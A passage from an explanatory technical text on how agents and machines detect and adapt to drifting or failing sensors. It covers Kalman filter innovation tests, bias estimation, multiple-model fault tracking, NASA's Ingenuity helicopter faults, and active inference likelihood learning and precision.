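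The advantage shrinks when the tiger stays hidden. The agent then has to rely on how often two reports in the same round agree, which falls from 74.5% to 52%. It needs about 60 such pairs, or 120 listens, to reach the same conclusion, and it still has to assume that the tiger stays in place between listens.

Change-point priors also multiply the computation, because the agent must combine every possible time of the last change with every possible history of the tiger. They suit abrupt failures better than slow ones. An ear that fades slightly each day never makes the jump the prior describes, so either the agent's estimate lags behind the ear's true accuracy, or the agent repeatedly infers abrupt changes that didn't happen and discards good data each time. The modeller must supply how often changes occur and what range of accuracies might follow one, and both are easier to estimate for a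 particular machine with a record of past faults.

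## A machine whose sensor drifts or fails

Ingenuity, a small helicopter that NASA flew on Mars from 2021 to 2024, has an unusually public record of sensor faults. *The Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Specified and Analyzed* (2025) explains that nobody could steer it from Earth because signals take at least five minutes to travel between the planets. Onboard software had to estimate the helicopter's position and speed from its sensors, several of which changed during the mission.

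### Wrong timestamps and a dead sensor

In flight, Ingenuity used an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which measures accelerations and rotation rates, along with a laser rangefinder and a camera pointed at the ground. Its software added up the IMU's readings to estimate position, speed and orientation. Small errors accumulated in these estimates, so the camera took 30 pictures a second to correct them. According to NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*, the software used each image's timestamp to predict where rocks and sand ripples should appear in it, then adjusted its estimates using the difference between the predicted and actual positions.

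On 22 May 2021, about 54 seconds into the sixth flight, the system lost one image, and every later image arrived with a wrong timestamp. The camera still worked, but each picture showed the ground at a different moment from the one on its label. Write $x_t$ for the helicopter's state at time $t$ and $h(x)$ for the view from state $x$. The observation function had changed from

$$y_t = h(x_t) + \text{noise} \qquad \text{to} \qquad y_t = h(x_{t+\delta}) + \text{noise}$$

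where $\delta$ is the timing error. The estimator went on assuming that $\delta$ was zero. At the planned speed of 4 metres per second, an error of a thirtieth of a second corresponds to 13 centimetres of travel. The software treated each mismatch as an error in its own estimates and "corrected" it, the control system reacted to the corrections, and the helicopter rocked back and forth, at times by more than 20 degrees.

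Nothing on board repaired the model, but Ingenuity still landed within about 5 metres of its target. NASA gives two main reasons. The control system had a wide margin for errors, including timing errors, and the designers had made the software ignore the camera during the last part of every descent. The rocking stopped once the software began ignoring the camera.

The engineers made the repair later. According to NASA's *Flight 8 Success, Software Updates, and Next Steps*, they suspected that taking 13-megapixel colour photographs had overloaded the processor, so they took none on flights 7 and 8. They also prepared an update that would let the helicopter detect and correct out-of-sync timestamps. Ingenuity took colour images again on flight 9.

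A year later, during the Martian winter, Ingenuity could no longer keep itself warm at night, and its internal temperature fell to about −80 °C. NASA's *Keeping Our Sense of Direction* reports that preflight checks then found that the inclinometer had failed. This sensor was a pair of accelerometers that measured the direction of gravity before takeoff, which gave the navigation software its starting estimate of the helicopter's tilt. It still sent data packets, but their contents no longer depended on the tilt. The navigation software could not account for this and would have treated the packets as measurements of gravity.

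The team had written a patch for this case before the helicopter reached Mars. The patch intercepts the garbage packets and substitutes packets built from the IMU's accelerometer readings, so the engineers could keep the same observation model. The IMU is somewhat less accurate at measuring a stationary tilt, but they judged it good enough for takeoff. Space Explored's *Ingenuity makes flight 29 after fixing a dead sensor* (2022) reports that the next flight covered 179 metres.

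### The Kalman filter

Ingenuity's estimator is a version of the *Kalman filter*, which R. E. Kalman published in 1960. The filter updates a belief about quantities that vary continuously, such as height or speed. When the errors follow bell curves and the system is linear, the belief is also a bell curve, so the filter needs to store only a mean and a variance for each quantity, plus the correlations between them.

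Take a single quantity $x$, say the helicopter's height. Before a measurement, the filter predicts $x$ with mean $\hat{x}^-$ and variance $P^-$. The measurement is $z = x + v$, where $v$ is random noise with variance $R$. The filter then computes

$$\nu = z - \hat{x}^-, \qquad S = P^- + R, \qquad K = \frac{P^-}{S}$$

$$\hat{x} = \hat{x}^- + K\nu, \qquad P = (1-K)\,P^-$$

Here $\nu$ is the *innovation*, the difference between the measurement and the prediction, and $S$ is the variance the innovation should have. The *Kalman gain* $K$ is the fraction of the innovation that the filter adds to its estimate. If the measurement noise is large compared with the uncertainty of the prediction, $K$ is small and the measurement has little effect on the estimate.

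In this example, the designer has to supply $R$, the part of the observation model that can go wrong. The formula for $P$ contains $R$ but not $z$, so the filter's computed uncertainty shrinks after every measurement, even when the measurement is far from what the filter predicted.

Suppose the predicted variance is 1 and the filter assumes a noise variance of 1. Its gain is 0.5, and it reports an error variance of 0.5 after the measurement. But the sensor has deteriorated, and the true noise variance is 9. The new estimate is half prediction and half measurement, so the real error variance is

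$$0.5^2 \times 1 + 0.5^2 \times 9 = 2.5$$

This is five times the variance the filter reports, and worse than the variance of 1 it would have had if it had ignored the measurement. With the correct value $R = 9$, the gain is 0.1 and the error variance is $0.9^2 \times 1 + 0.1^2 \times 9 = 0.9$, so the bad sensor still helps slightly if the filter has the right model of it.

Those figures describe one step from a correct prediction. If the height also drifts at random between measurements, with variance 0.5 each time, errors carry over from one step to the next. The filter with the wrong noise value still reports an error variance of 0.5, but its real error variance settles at about 3.2, compared with 1.9 for a filter that has the correct noise value.

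### Detecting the change

The filter can compare its innovations with their predicted size. The usual measure is the *normalised innovation squared*, which is $\nu^2/S$ in one dimension. *Kalman Filter Tuning with Bayesian Optimization* (2019) explains that its average should be close to the number of quantities measured, which is 1 here. In the example, the innovations have a variance of $1 + 9 = 10$, but the filter calculates $S$ as 2, so the average is 5. The calculation doesn't require the true height, so a machine can run it during normal operation, as *Weak in the NEES?* (2018) notes.

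A single measurement is weak evidence of a fault. The normalised innovation squared exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time in a healthy filter and 38% of the time with the deteriorated sensor. A test that averages this statistic over ten independent innovations detects the fault about 96% of the time, with the same 5% rate of false alarms.

Detecting a fault is easier than diagnosing it. *Invariant Extended Kalman Filtering Using Two Position Receivers for Extended Pose Estimation* (2021) explains that an average above 1 may mean the filter's variances are too small or its estimates are biased. *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) notes that the innovations of a badly tuned filter can have the wrong mean as well as the wrong variance. If the noise variance were still 1 but the sensor suddenly began to read 2.8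 too high, the first normalised innovation squared would also average about 5.

Extra noise and an offset look different at first, because noise scatters the innovations on both sides of zero while an offset pushes them all one way. But this one-sided shift fades quickly as the estimate moves towards the false readings. With a gain of 0.5, the average innovation falls from 2.8 to 1.4 and then to 0.7. After five or six measurements, the innovations look normal again and the estimate is wrong by 2.8.

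The fault might also lie in the prediction. Suppose the sensor is fine but gusts have made the helicopter much less predictable, so the true predicted variance is 9 and the noise variance is 1. The innovations still have variance 10, the normalised average is still 5 and the real error variance is still 2.5, but the correct gain is now 0.9. An engineer who blamed the sensor and cut the gain to 0.1 would raise the error variance to 7.3.

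The signs of successive innovations help distinguish these two cases. If the sensor is noisier than the model assumes, the filter overcorrects after each measurement, and the next innovation tends to have the opposite sign. If the world is less predictable than the model assumes, the filter's estimate lags behind the true state, and successive innovations tend to have the same sign.

### Response one: raise the noise estimate

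If the sensor has become noisier, the filter can estimate the new noise from its own innovations. It stores the last $N$ innovations, averages their squares, subtracts the variance that comes from the prediction, and uses the result as its new noise value:

$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nu_i^2 - P^-$$

In the example, this gives an estimate of $R$ of $10 - 1 = 9$, and the error variance falls from 2.5 to 0.9. Choosing $N$ involves the same compromise as discounting old counts. With 20 innovations, the average squared innovation of 10 has a standard error of about 3, so the estimate of $R$ is rough. With 200, the standard error falls to about 1, but the filter takes ten times as long to replace its old data.

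Many filters also have a *gate*, which discards any measurement too far from the prediction. This protects the estimate from wild readings, but it also removes much of the evidence that the sensor has changed. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) shows that the usual test is not valid for the measurements that pass the gate. With a gate at two standard deviations, those measurements have a normalised average of 0.77 rather than 1 in a healthy filter. The deteriorated sensor's average falls from 5 to about 1.2, which looks nearly healthy. The share of rejected measurements is more revealing, rising from 5% to 37%.

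At the extreme, an engineer can treat the noise as infinite and ignore the reading. Ingenuity's team did this for part of the camera's view. NASA's *Dusty Flight 19 Completed and Looking Ahead to Flight 20* describes how a dust storm in early 2022 left debris around the edge of the camera window, where the software might mistake it for features on the ground. The team compared images from before and after the storm and uploaded a mask marking the regions the software should ignore.

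Raising the filter's estimate of sensor noise delays the error from a steady offset but does little to reduce its eventual size. Even at a gain of 0.1, the filter's state estimate absorbs 88% of the offset within 20 measurements.

### Response two: estimate the bias

The filter can instead treat the offset as one more unknown. This is state augmentation in which the added variable is a number rather than one of a list of conditions. The measurement becomes $z = x + b + v$, where $b$ is the sensor's *bias*, and the filter keeps a mean and variance for both $x$ and $b$.

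Each innovation now updates two estimates. Suppose the predicted variance is 1 for the height and 4 for the bias, the noise variance is 1, and the two predictions are uncorrelated. The innovation should then have a variance of 6. If the measurement is 3 higher than predicted, the filter raises the height by $\tfrac{1}{6} \times 3 = 0.5$ and the bias by $\tfrac{4}{6} \times 3 = 2$. The sensor bias gets the larger correction because its estimate was more uncertain.

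*Profiling Near-Surface Winds on Mars Using Attitude Data from Mars 2020 Ingenuity* (2024) reports that the helicopter's filter estimated the biases of the accelerometer and gyroscope in its IMU, along with its position, velocity and orientation. The software then subtracted these biases from new IMU readings. Even a small bias matters because integration magnifies it. If an accelerometer reads 0.01 metres per second squared too high, the estimated position of a hovering helicopter will be off by 18 metres after a minute. The camera reveals the error because the ground in its pictures isn't moving.

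A bias may also drift, so the filter needs a rule for how it changes. *Preliminary Design of the Dragonfly Navigation Filter* (2023) describes the plan for a NASA rotorcraft that will fly on Saturn's moon Titan. It gives separate biases to two IMUs and two pressure altimeters, and models each as a first-order Gauss–Markov process:

$$b_{k+1} = \varphi\, b_k + w_k, \qquad 0 < \varphi < 1$$

The random term $w_k$ makes the bias wander, and the factor $\varphi$ pulls it back towards zero.

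Some sensors have a *scale error*, which grows with the quantity measured: $z = (1+s)\,x + v$. An altimeter that reads 3% too high shows 10.3 metres at a height of 10 metres, and so does an altimeter with a constant bias of 0.3 metres. After a descent to 5 metres, the first shows 5.15 and the second 5.3. The filter can therefore tell the two errors apart when the height changes, provided another sensor measures the change.

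Without such a reference, bias estimation can fail completely. Suppose a robot moves at random and has one position sensor, whose bias also drifts at random. The sensor reports $p_t + b_t$, the position plus the bias. Adding any sequence of numbers to the positions and subtracting it from the biases leaves every reading unchanged, so the robot cannot tell whether it moved a metre east or its sensor drifted by a metre.

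A Kalman filter still produces an answer by dividing each change between motion and bias according to the drift rates the designer gave it. If the designer assigned 90% of the variance to motion and 10% to bias, the filter attributes most of each change to motion. With the percentages reversed, it attributes most of each change to bias, but the two filters have the same innovations and pass the same tests. A second position sensor or a reliable report that the wheels hadn't turned would help distinguish motion from bias.

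Ingenuity had a milder version of this problem with hills. Its software assumed flat ground, so its model left out the terrain's effect on the camera's view. According to NASA's *Flight 34 Was Short But Significant*, the software treated rising or falling ground as sideways movement by the helicopter and steered to counter it, which made the helicopter actually veer. In late 2022 the team installed elevation maps of the crater, which gave the software an outside reference to distinguish a slope from a change of course.

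### Response three: track a list of sensor modes

Some faults are abrupt. A sensor may work normally, become noisy, or stick at one value, and each of these *sensor modes* has its own observation function. An engineer can run one Kalman filter per mode and track the probability of each mode.

The sensor can switch modes at any step, so with two modes there are over a million possible histories after 20 steps, each with its own estimate. The *interacting multiple model* method, or IMM, avoids tracking them all by blending the estimates at every step, so it never needs more filters than there are modes. *Fault Detection and Identification* (2016) sets out the procedure. Let $\mu_i$ be the current probability of mode $i$, and $\Pi_{ij}$ the probability of switching from mode $i$ to mode $j$.

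1. Predict the probability of each mode: $c_j = \sum_i \Pi_{ij}\,\mu_i$.
2. Give each filter $j$ a starting estimate that blends the estimates of all the filters. The weight on filter $i$ is $\Pi_{ij}\mu_i / c_j$, the probability that the sensor was in mode $i$ if it is now in mode $j$. The starting variance also includes the disagreement between the filters.
3. Run each filter on the new measurement with its own observation model, which gives an innovation $\nu_j$ with expected variance $S_j$.
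4. Update the mode probabilities in proportion to how well each filter predicted the measurement:

$$\mu_j' \propto c_j\,\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi S_j}}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\nu_j^2}{2S_j}\right)$$

5. Average the filters' estimates with these probabilities to get a single output.

In the earlier example, the sensor's noise variance is 1 when it is working and 9 when it is noisy, and the predicted variance is 1. Suppose the sensor was certainly working at the previous step and has a 5% chance of switching modes at each step. An innovation of 4 is about 11 times as likely if the sensor is noisy, so the probability of the noisy mode rises from 5% to 37%. The working-mode filter would move its estimate by 2 and the noisy-mode filter by 0.4, so the combined estimate, weighted by the probability of each mode, moves by 1.4. If the next innovation is also 4 in size and the predicted variances are still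 about 1, the probability of the noisy mode rises to 87%. Any innovation smaller than about 2 in size is evidence that the sensor is working.

The modes can differ in the matrix that links the state to the measurement as well as in their noise, as in the version that *Bias-Variance Trade-off in Kalman Filter-Based Disturbance Observers* (2024) describes. A stuck sensor is then a mode in which the state has no effect on the measurement. *Sensor Fault Detection, Isolation and Identification Using Multiple Model-based Hybrid Kalman Filter* (2015) applies a bank of filters to a gas turbine with five sensors for temperature, pressure and shaft speed. One filter represents the healthy engine, and each of the other five represents a fault in a different sensor. Covering every combination of working and faulty sensors would take 32 filters. The tests include biases of only 3%.

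The list of modes also has to be right. *Particle-Filter-Enabled Real-Time Sensor Fault Detection Without a Model of Faults* (2016) notes that engineers usually have a model of a working sensor but may be unable to predict every way it can fail. They can add a catch-all mode that spreads its probability over all possible readings. This mode catches implausible readings, but it may miss a fault that produces plausible ones, such as Ingenuity's mistimed but otherwise good images of Mars.

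### Faults that look the same

Two modes may also predict the same readings. The operator can then try to tell them apart by choosing an action for which their predictions differ. *Optimal Active Fault Detection in Inverter-Based Grids* (2022) does this for electrical grids by adding a small disturbance to the input, so that a faulty grid and a healthy one respond differently.

Schreiber, Eddy and Kochenderfer (2026) study a harder case in *Fault-Aware MPC for Robotic Fleet Communications Scheduling*. An operator has just launched a fleet of satellites and can contact each one only briefly. A satellite that fails to answer may have a broken transceiver, which to the operator is a sensing fault and is harmless for now. It may instead have a failed deployment, a fault in the world that will drain its batteries within 6 to 24 hours. Both faults make contact impossible, so repeated failed contacts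 don't change how likely one is relative to the other.

Listening for the satellite's emergency beacon helps distinguish a broken transceiver, which is harmless, from a failed deployment, which is lethal. In the simulations, a satellite with a broken transceiver has an 80% chance of being heard on the beacon frequency, while one with a failed deployment has a 5% chance. Hearing the beacon therefore favours a broken transceiver by 16 to 1, and silence favours a failed deployment by almost 5 to 1. The planner keeps a probability for each fault, updates it by the same predict-and-reweigh rule as an interacting multiple model (IMM) filter, and gives extra value to actions that should reduce its uncertainty about the fault.

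With 100 satellites and six ground stations, this planner saved 59.8% of the satellites with lethal faults. A planner that tracked only whether each satellite was alive saved 9.0%. With 140 satellites and three stations, the figures were 24.1% and 3.0%. Schreiber and colleagues attribute the improvement to the planner's ability to tell the two faults apart. But the simpler planner lacked both separate fault modes and a reward for information, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. The simulation also included only faults on the planner's list.

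### Sensors that wear out with use

So far the faults have come from outside. In other cases each reading damages the sensor, so measuring now makes later measurements worse. Suppose a robot is measuring a fixed quantity with a noise variance of 1, and every reading multiplies that variance by 1.5. The information in a reading is one over its noise variance, and the total from endless readings is

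$$1 + \frac{1}{1.5} + \frac{1}{1.5^2} + \cdots = 3$$

The robot can never learn more than it would from three readings with an undamaged sensor. If the quantity also changes over time, early readings go out of date, so the robot has a reason to delay some of its readings.

Al Ahdab, Leth and Tan (2025), in *Optimal Sensor Scheduling and Selection for Continuous-Discrete Kalman Filtering with Auxiliary Dynamics*, plan measurements for a robot that monitors a process in a radioactive zone. It has two sensors, and the more accurate one uses more energy and is more easily damaged. If $d$ is the distance to the process and $\zeta_s$ is the damage that sensor $s$ has accumulated, its noise variance is

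$$R_s = R_{s,\max}\; e^{\,r_s d^2}\; e^{\,r_s \zeta_s}$$

where $R_{s,\max}$ and $r_s$ are constants. Each measurement increases $\zeta_s$, and the increase is largest close to the process, where the readings are also most accurate.

Choosing the exact moment of every measurement is a hard combinatorial problem, so the method first chooses the robot's route and a measurement rate for each sensor at each time. Because these rates vary smoothly, a standard optimiser can adjust them to reduce an upper bound on the filter's average uncertainty. The method then divides the period into intervals that each contain one expected measurement and places one measurement in each interval.

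Al Ahdab and colleagues compared this schedule with three others on the same route. For the sampled schedule, they drew several random sets of measurement times from the same optimised rates and kept the best set. For the greedy schedule, they chose whichever reading had the best immediate balance of benefit and cost. The random schedule used random measurement times.

| Schedule | Average uncertainty | Average damage | Average stored energy |
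|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised | 1.90 | 0.09 | 21.5 |
| Sampled | 1.92 | 0.08 | 22.3 |
| Greedy | 2.61 | 0.19 | −1.7 |
| Random | 2.23 | 0.79 | −17.4 |

The optimised schedule had the lowest average uncertainty. The sampled schedule came close and did slightly less damage, but it required generating and comparing several candidates. The greedy and random schedules had negative average energy, which a real robot could not have, so they would have failed even if their estimates had been better. The method chose the route to suit the optimised rates, which may have put the greedy and random schedules at a disadvantage.

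The planner also knew exactly how much damage each reading would do. A Kalman filter's variance doesn't depend on the measured values, so the planner could set the whole schedule in advance. But if the radiation were stronger than expected, the schedule wouldn't change, and the filter would understate its errors, as in the example with a noise variance of 9. A robot with an uncertain damage law would need to check its innovations and replan.

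### What a degraded sensor can still distinguish

Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Finite Reliability Representations*, measure what a sensor loses as it degrades. They take two beliefs, $b$ and $b'$, and work out the probability of each possible next observation under both. The *distinguishability* of the beliefs is the total variation distance between the two sets of probabilities:

$$d(b,b') = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{o}\big|\Pr(o \mid b) - \Pr(o \mid b')\big|$$

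It is 0 if the next observation cannot help separate the beliefs, and 1 if the observation is certain to help. When the agent can choose among actions, Yoon and Kim use the largest value any action gives.

They prove that passing a sensor's readings through any further source of random error cannot increase this distance. They also show that if a fraction $\lambda$ of readings is replaced by readings unrelated to the state, the distance is multiplied by exactly $1 - \lambda$. For an agent at the two doors with an accuracy of 0.85, the distance between "certainly left" and "certainly right" is 0.7. Replacing half of its reports with coin flips lowers its accuracy to 0.675 and the distance to 0.35. For the Kalman filter's sensor, raising the noise variance from 1 to 9 lowers the distance between two known heights 2 units apart from 0.68 to 0.26.

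Yoon and Kim caution against concluding that an agent with a poor sensor can manage with a coarser set of beliefs, because worse sensing can make the remaining uncertainty matter more for the decision. Two beliefs can also have a distance of zero under every action and still require different choices. The result concerns random degradation. A known, constant bias doesn't reduce the distance, because the agent can subtract it. An unknown bias leaves as much information in the readings as before, but it can ruin the estimates of an agent that assumes there is no bias.

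Ingenuity's last flight shows that what a machine can distinguish depends on its surroundings as well as its sensor. On 18 January 2024, the helicopter made a short vertical hop over steep, nearly featureless sand ripples. JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) reports that about 20 seconds after takeoff, the navigation system could not find enough features to track. In the investigators' most likely scenario, poor velocity estimates led to a hard landing with too much sideways speed, and the rotor blades snapped. The camera was probably working properly. Over smooth sand, its pictures look much the same whether the helicopter is drifting or not, so adjusting the noise or bias in the sensor model could not have supplied the missing information.

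### Planning around an ageing machine

Everything on a machine ages, including its batteries, memory and processor. In *Machines that know they are aging*, Chin, Zhang and Venkateshkumar (2026) propose that the planner track this aging. Their example is an underwater vehicle that has inspected pipelines for two years. Its battery holds less charge and its depth sensors have drifted, but its software still plans missions as if the vehicle were new. They call the eventual result "agnostic collapse", a failure caused by accumulated wear rather than any one broken part.

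Chin and colleagues propose a machine that scores the health of its power, sensing, memory and computation from 0 to 1, and updates the scores using physical models of how components wear out. As the scores fall, the planner switches to simpler calculations and shorter plans and puts the most valuable tasks first. It also rations the machine's remaining life among its goals, first by saving resources and finally by shutting down everything except a small core. They want this to happen gradually because a machine that enters a safe mode too early wastes capacity it still has.

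The paper mentions simulations of a marine vehicle in which software that ignores ageing performs well at first and then gets worse, but it gives no figures, so the proposal is still largely untested. It also acknowledges that models of wear become less accurate as conditions vary, and that constant monitoring uses some of the capacity it is meant to protect.

A single health score discards too much information, particularly for sensing. A score of 0.7 could describe an altimeter that is noisy, is biased or sometimes sends nothing, and each fault calls for a different response. Schreiber and colleagues' simpler planner had a similar weakness, since it reduced every fault to a probability that the satellite was alive. A score might be adequate for deciding how ambitious a mission to attempt, but estimation would still require knowing which observation function had changed and how.

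Chin and colleagues also worry that a machine that changes its plans because it infers that it is wearing out may do things its designers did not expect or authorise. They recommend explicit, auditable rules for such changes, and human confirmation where possible. Engineers could not have confirmed a change during a flight on Mars, because a signal to Earth takes at least five minutes and Ingenuity's last flight lasted only 32 seconds. They would have had to approve the rules before takeoff.

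## An active inference agent that learns and adjusts its observation model

Ingenuity's engineers changed its observation model because a sensor had changed. In *active inference*, a framework that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others developed to model the brain, an agent changes its observation model all the time, as a normal part of perceiving. It updates the model slowly by keeping counts of what it has observed, and it can raise or lower its trust in the whole model from one moment to the next. Researchers in the field interpret these changes in trust as attention.

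### The likelihood matrix

An active inference agent has a *generative model*, which represents how hidden states of the world produce its observations. When the states and observations come in finite lists, this is a POMDP in different notation. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, write it as a set of tables, and the one that describes sensing is the *likelihood matrix* $A$. Each column is a state, each row is an observation, and each entry is the probability of that observation in that state. For the agent at the two doors, with an accuracy of 0.85,

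$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.85 & 0.15 \\ 0.15 & 0.85 \end{pmatrix}$$

$A$ is the agent's observation model. Its columns stand for "tiger on the left" and "tiger on the right", and its rows stand for the two reports.

The agent perceives by combining $A$ with its prediction of the next state, much as in the ordinary belief update. Exact Bayesian inference often takes too much computation, so the agent looks for an approximate belief that minimises *variational free energy*, which is lowest when the approximation is exact. To reduce the computation, Friston's group and most others assume that the agent's beliefs about the state and about $A$ are independent. This *mean-field* approximation matters a great deal for an agent that is learning about its own sensor.

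### Counting with guesses

The agent stores its knowledge of $A$ as a table of Dirichlet counts, $a$. After each observation it updates the table:

$$a \leftarrow a + o \otimes s$$

Here $o$ is a list with a 1 for the observation that occurred and 0 for the rest, $s$ is the agent's belief about the state, and $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other. The agent therefore splits each observation among the states in proportion to how likely it thinks each one is. *pymdp* (2022), which describes a software library for active inference, derives the rule for learning $A$ from approximate Bayesian inference.

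Suppose the agent starts with counts of 5 correct and 3 wrong reports for each side, and hears "left" twice. After the first report it gives "left" a probability of 0.625, so it adds 0.625 to its count of correct "left" reports and 0.375 to its count of wrong ones. After the second report the probability rises to 0.73. The Bayes-adaptive POMDP, which tracks a separate set of counts for each possible history, gives 0.714, so the agent's shortcut introduces only a small error.

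If the agent then learns that the tiger was on the right, both reports were errors. The Bayes-adaptive agent has kept the counts for this possibility, and it estimates its accuracy on that side as $5/10 = 0.5$. The active inference agent has already divided the reports between the two sides and can't undo the division. It estimates the same accuracy as $5/8.65 \approx 0.58$, and its counts for the left-hand side still include 1.35 correct reports that never happened.

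Whether this error occurs depends partly on when the agent updates the counts. *On efficient computation in active inference* (2023) uses a rule that updates them within a trial, as in the example. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) updates them at the end of the trial, which would avoid the error if the agent discovers the tiger's position before then and revises its earlier beliefs.

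A worse problem arises if the agent never finds out where the tiger is. Suppose it listens once per round for 1,000 rounds without opening a door, and the tiger is equally likely to be on either side. If the ear is equally accurate on both sides, these single reports carry no information about its accuracy. The rule nevertheless adds about 0.625 of a correct report and 0.375 of a wrong one each time. By the end, the agent has about 508 counts for each side. Its estimate is still roughly 0.625, but the standard deviation of that estimate has fallen from 0.16 to 0.02. The agent has become almost certain of its starting guess because it counted its own guesses as data. If it then began to learn the tiger's location after each report, it would need about 500 such reports for each side to move its estimate halfway to the true accuracy of 0.85.

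*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) describes a related failure. When an agent infers states inaccurately, for instance because its mean-field approximation is too severe, it accumulates counts "in the wrong locations" and doesn't learn the true likelihood.

### Actions that teach the agent about its sensor

An active inference agent chooses actions by their *expected free energy*, $G$. The lower the value of $G$, the more probable the action. Looking one step ahead, for an action $u$,

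$$G(u) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln P(o \mid c)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\,D\big[Q(s \mid o,u)\,\|\,Q(s \mid u)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\,D\big[Q(A \mid s,o,u)\,\|\,Q(A)\big]$$

The first term favours observations that the agent prefers. The framework expresses preferences as probabilities, $P(o \mid c)$, so the agent "expects" the outcomes it likes. In the other two terms, $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, and $Q$ marks the agent's own beliefs. The middle term rewards actions from which the agent should learn about the hidden state. The last term, called *novelty*, rewards actions from which it should learn about $A$.

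For an ear with two possible reports, novelty is roughly $1/(2n)$ nats, where $n$ is the total count for the state in question. For comparison, the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question gives 0.69 nats. One listen gives 0.058 nats of novelty when the counts are 5 and 3, but only about 0.0006 when they are 500 and 300. *An Active Inference Model of the Optimism Bias* describes the same effect. The novelty term shrinks as the agent gains experience, so the agent has less reason to explore.

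Novelty measures what the agent would learn about $A$ from the observation *and the state together*. At the two doors, the agent's first listen gives 0.032 nats of information about the tiger and, by the formula, 0.058 nats about the ear. But the first report alone gives no information about the accuracy of an ear that is equally accurate on both sides. After a report of "left", the agent learns only that its ear is probably better than it thought if the tiger is on the left and worse if it is on the right. An exact Bayesian agent would store that link and use it later. The mean-field agent discards it, so it values listening partly for information that its own learning rule cannot keep.

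Large counts also bring novelty close to zero, whether or not the agent has learned anything. The agent that listened 1,000 times and learned nothing would see almost no value in testing its ear further. The same would happen if the ear deteriorated after a long period of real learning, because the formula never reduces old counts.

### How much of this is new?

Bayes-adaptive planning already uses Dirichlet counts for an unknown sensor and chooses actions partly for the information they will provide. For learning $A$, active inference adds a less computationally demanding approximation to the same Bayesian problem. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) supports this reading, because it uses standard mean-field methods, without expected free energy, both to learn model parameters and to update beliefs about policies. The framework's supporters don't claim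 much more. Whyte, Corcoran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference*, write that its novelty is its generality rather than any unique predictions, and that many narrower models are consistent with it or equivalent to it.

The objectives do differ. A Bayes-adaptive planner values information only for the reward it will bring later. In its last round of the tiger problem, it won't give up any reward to learn how accurately it hears, beyond what helps with the current tiger. An agent that minimizes expected free energy also values information for its own sake, with a fixed weight relative to its preferences, however many rounds remain.

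A simulation by Friston and colleagues shows the consequence. An agent faces three coloured balls, sees only the one it is looking at, and has to name the correct colour. If the centre ball is green, the answer is green. If it is red, the answer is the colour of the left-hand ball, and if it is blue, the colour of the right-hand one. The agent, which knows the rule, looks at the centre ball and finds it red, looks left, finds red again, and answers "red". While it goes on giving that answer, it also looks at the right-hand ball, whose colour cannot affect the result. This does no harm, because the task has no penalty for looking. If there were a small penalty, a planner that maximised only reward would not look at the right-hand ball, but an active inference agent might.

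Such an agent may explore usefully where a planner with a short horizon would find no reward in exploring, but it may also waste effort on a sensor it will never need. Whether its exploration is useful depends on the scale of its preferences, which the modeller sets. In the three-ball task, a correct answer has a log-probability 2 nats above that of no feedback, and a wrong answer has one 6 nats below it. Doubling both numbers would leave the ranking of outcomes unchanged but halve the relative value of information.

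Active inference also treats rewards as observations. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* points out that learning the reward probabilities of actions amounts to learning a likelihood matrix. An agent that opens a door would therefore learn from what it finds behind it, as a Bayes-adaptive agent does if its update includes rewards.

### Precision as an exponent

Counts change slowly. For faster changes, the agent has a *precision*, $\gamma$, that controls how sharply its observation model ties observations to states. Bellingrath (2024), in *The emergence of subjective temporality*, gives the usual definition, which raises every entry of $A$ to the power $\gamma$ and then rescales each column to add up to 1:

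$$A^{(\gamma)}_{os} = \frac{A_{os}^{\,\gamma}}{\sum_{o'} A_{o's}^{\,\gamma}}$$

For a column with entries 0.85 and 0.15, this gives:

| $\gamma$ | Probability of a correct report | Probability of a wrong report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

With an exponent of 2, one report moves the agent's belief as far as two reports would with an exponent of 1. With an exponent of 0.5, two reports move the belief as far as one would with an exponent of 1, and with an exponent of 0, reports have no effect.

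Changing the exponent $\gamma$ is equivalent to changing the measurement noise variance in a Kalman filter. If a measurement has bell-curve noise with variance $R$, raising its likelihood to the power $\gamma$ and rescaling gives a bell curve with variance $R/\gamma$. A filter that raises its estimate of the noise variance from 1 to 9 therefore lowers its precision to one ninth.

A single exponent $\gamma$ can only make the whole modelled sensor sharper or blurrier, so it can account for extra noise but not for an offset, a reversal of left and right, or a sensor stuck on one reading. If an ear were stuck, the agent could sensibly set $\gamma$ to zero and ignore it, but its model would still predict an even mixture of "left" and "right", so the agent would keep being surprised by the constant reading.

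### Attention that the agent can change

Sandved-Smith, Hesp and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a computational phenomenology of mental action*, use precision to model a person who is trying to concentrate. Their agent has to keep its attention on a perceptual object while its mind sometimes wanders. The model has three levels:

- The lowest level infers what the agent is perceiving.
- The middle level has two states, focused and distracted, which set the precision of perception at the level below.
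- The top level represents *meta-awareness*, how aware the agent is of where its attention is. It sets the precision of the mapping from which the agent infers whether it is focused or distracted.

The agent can act on the middle level as well as on the world. A *mental action* changes the agent's attentional state, for instance from distracted back to focused. The agent selects mental actions by expected free energy, as it does its other actions.

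Some invented numbers show how the parts work together. Let the agent hear a series of tones, of which one in ten is an "oddball" that differs from the rest, and let it identify each tone with the 0.85 matrix. Focus sets the exponent to 2 and distraction sets it to 0.5. When a tone sounds odd, the focused agent gives an oddball a probability of

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.97}{0.1 \times 0.97 + 0.9 \times 0.03} \approx 0.78$$

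When 0.70 and 0.30 replace 0.97 and 0.03, the distracted agent reaches only 0.21 and continues as if nothing had happened.

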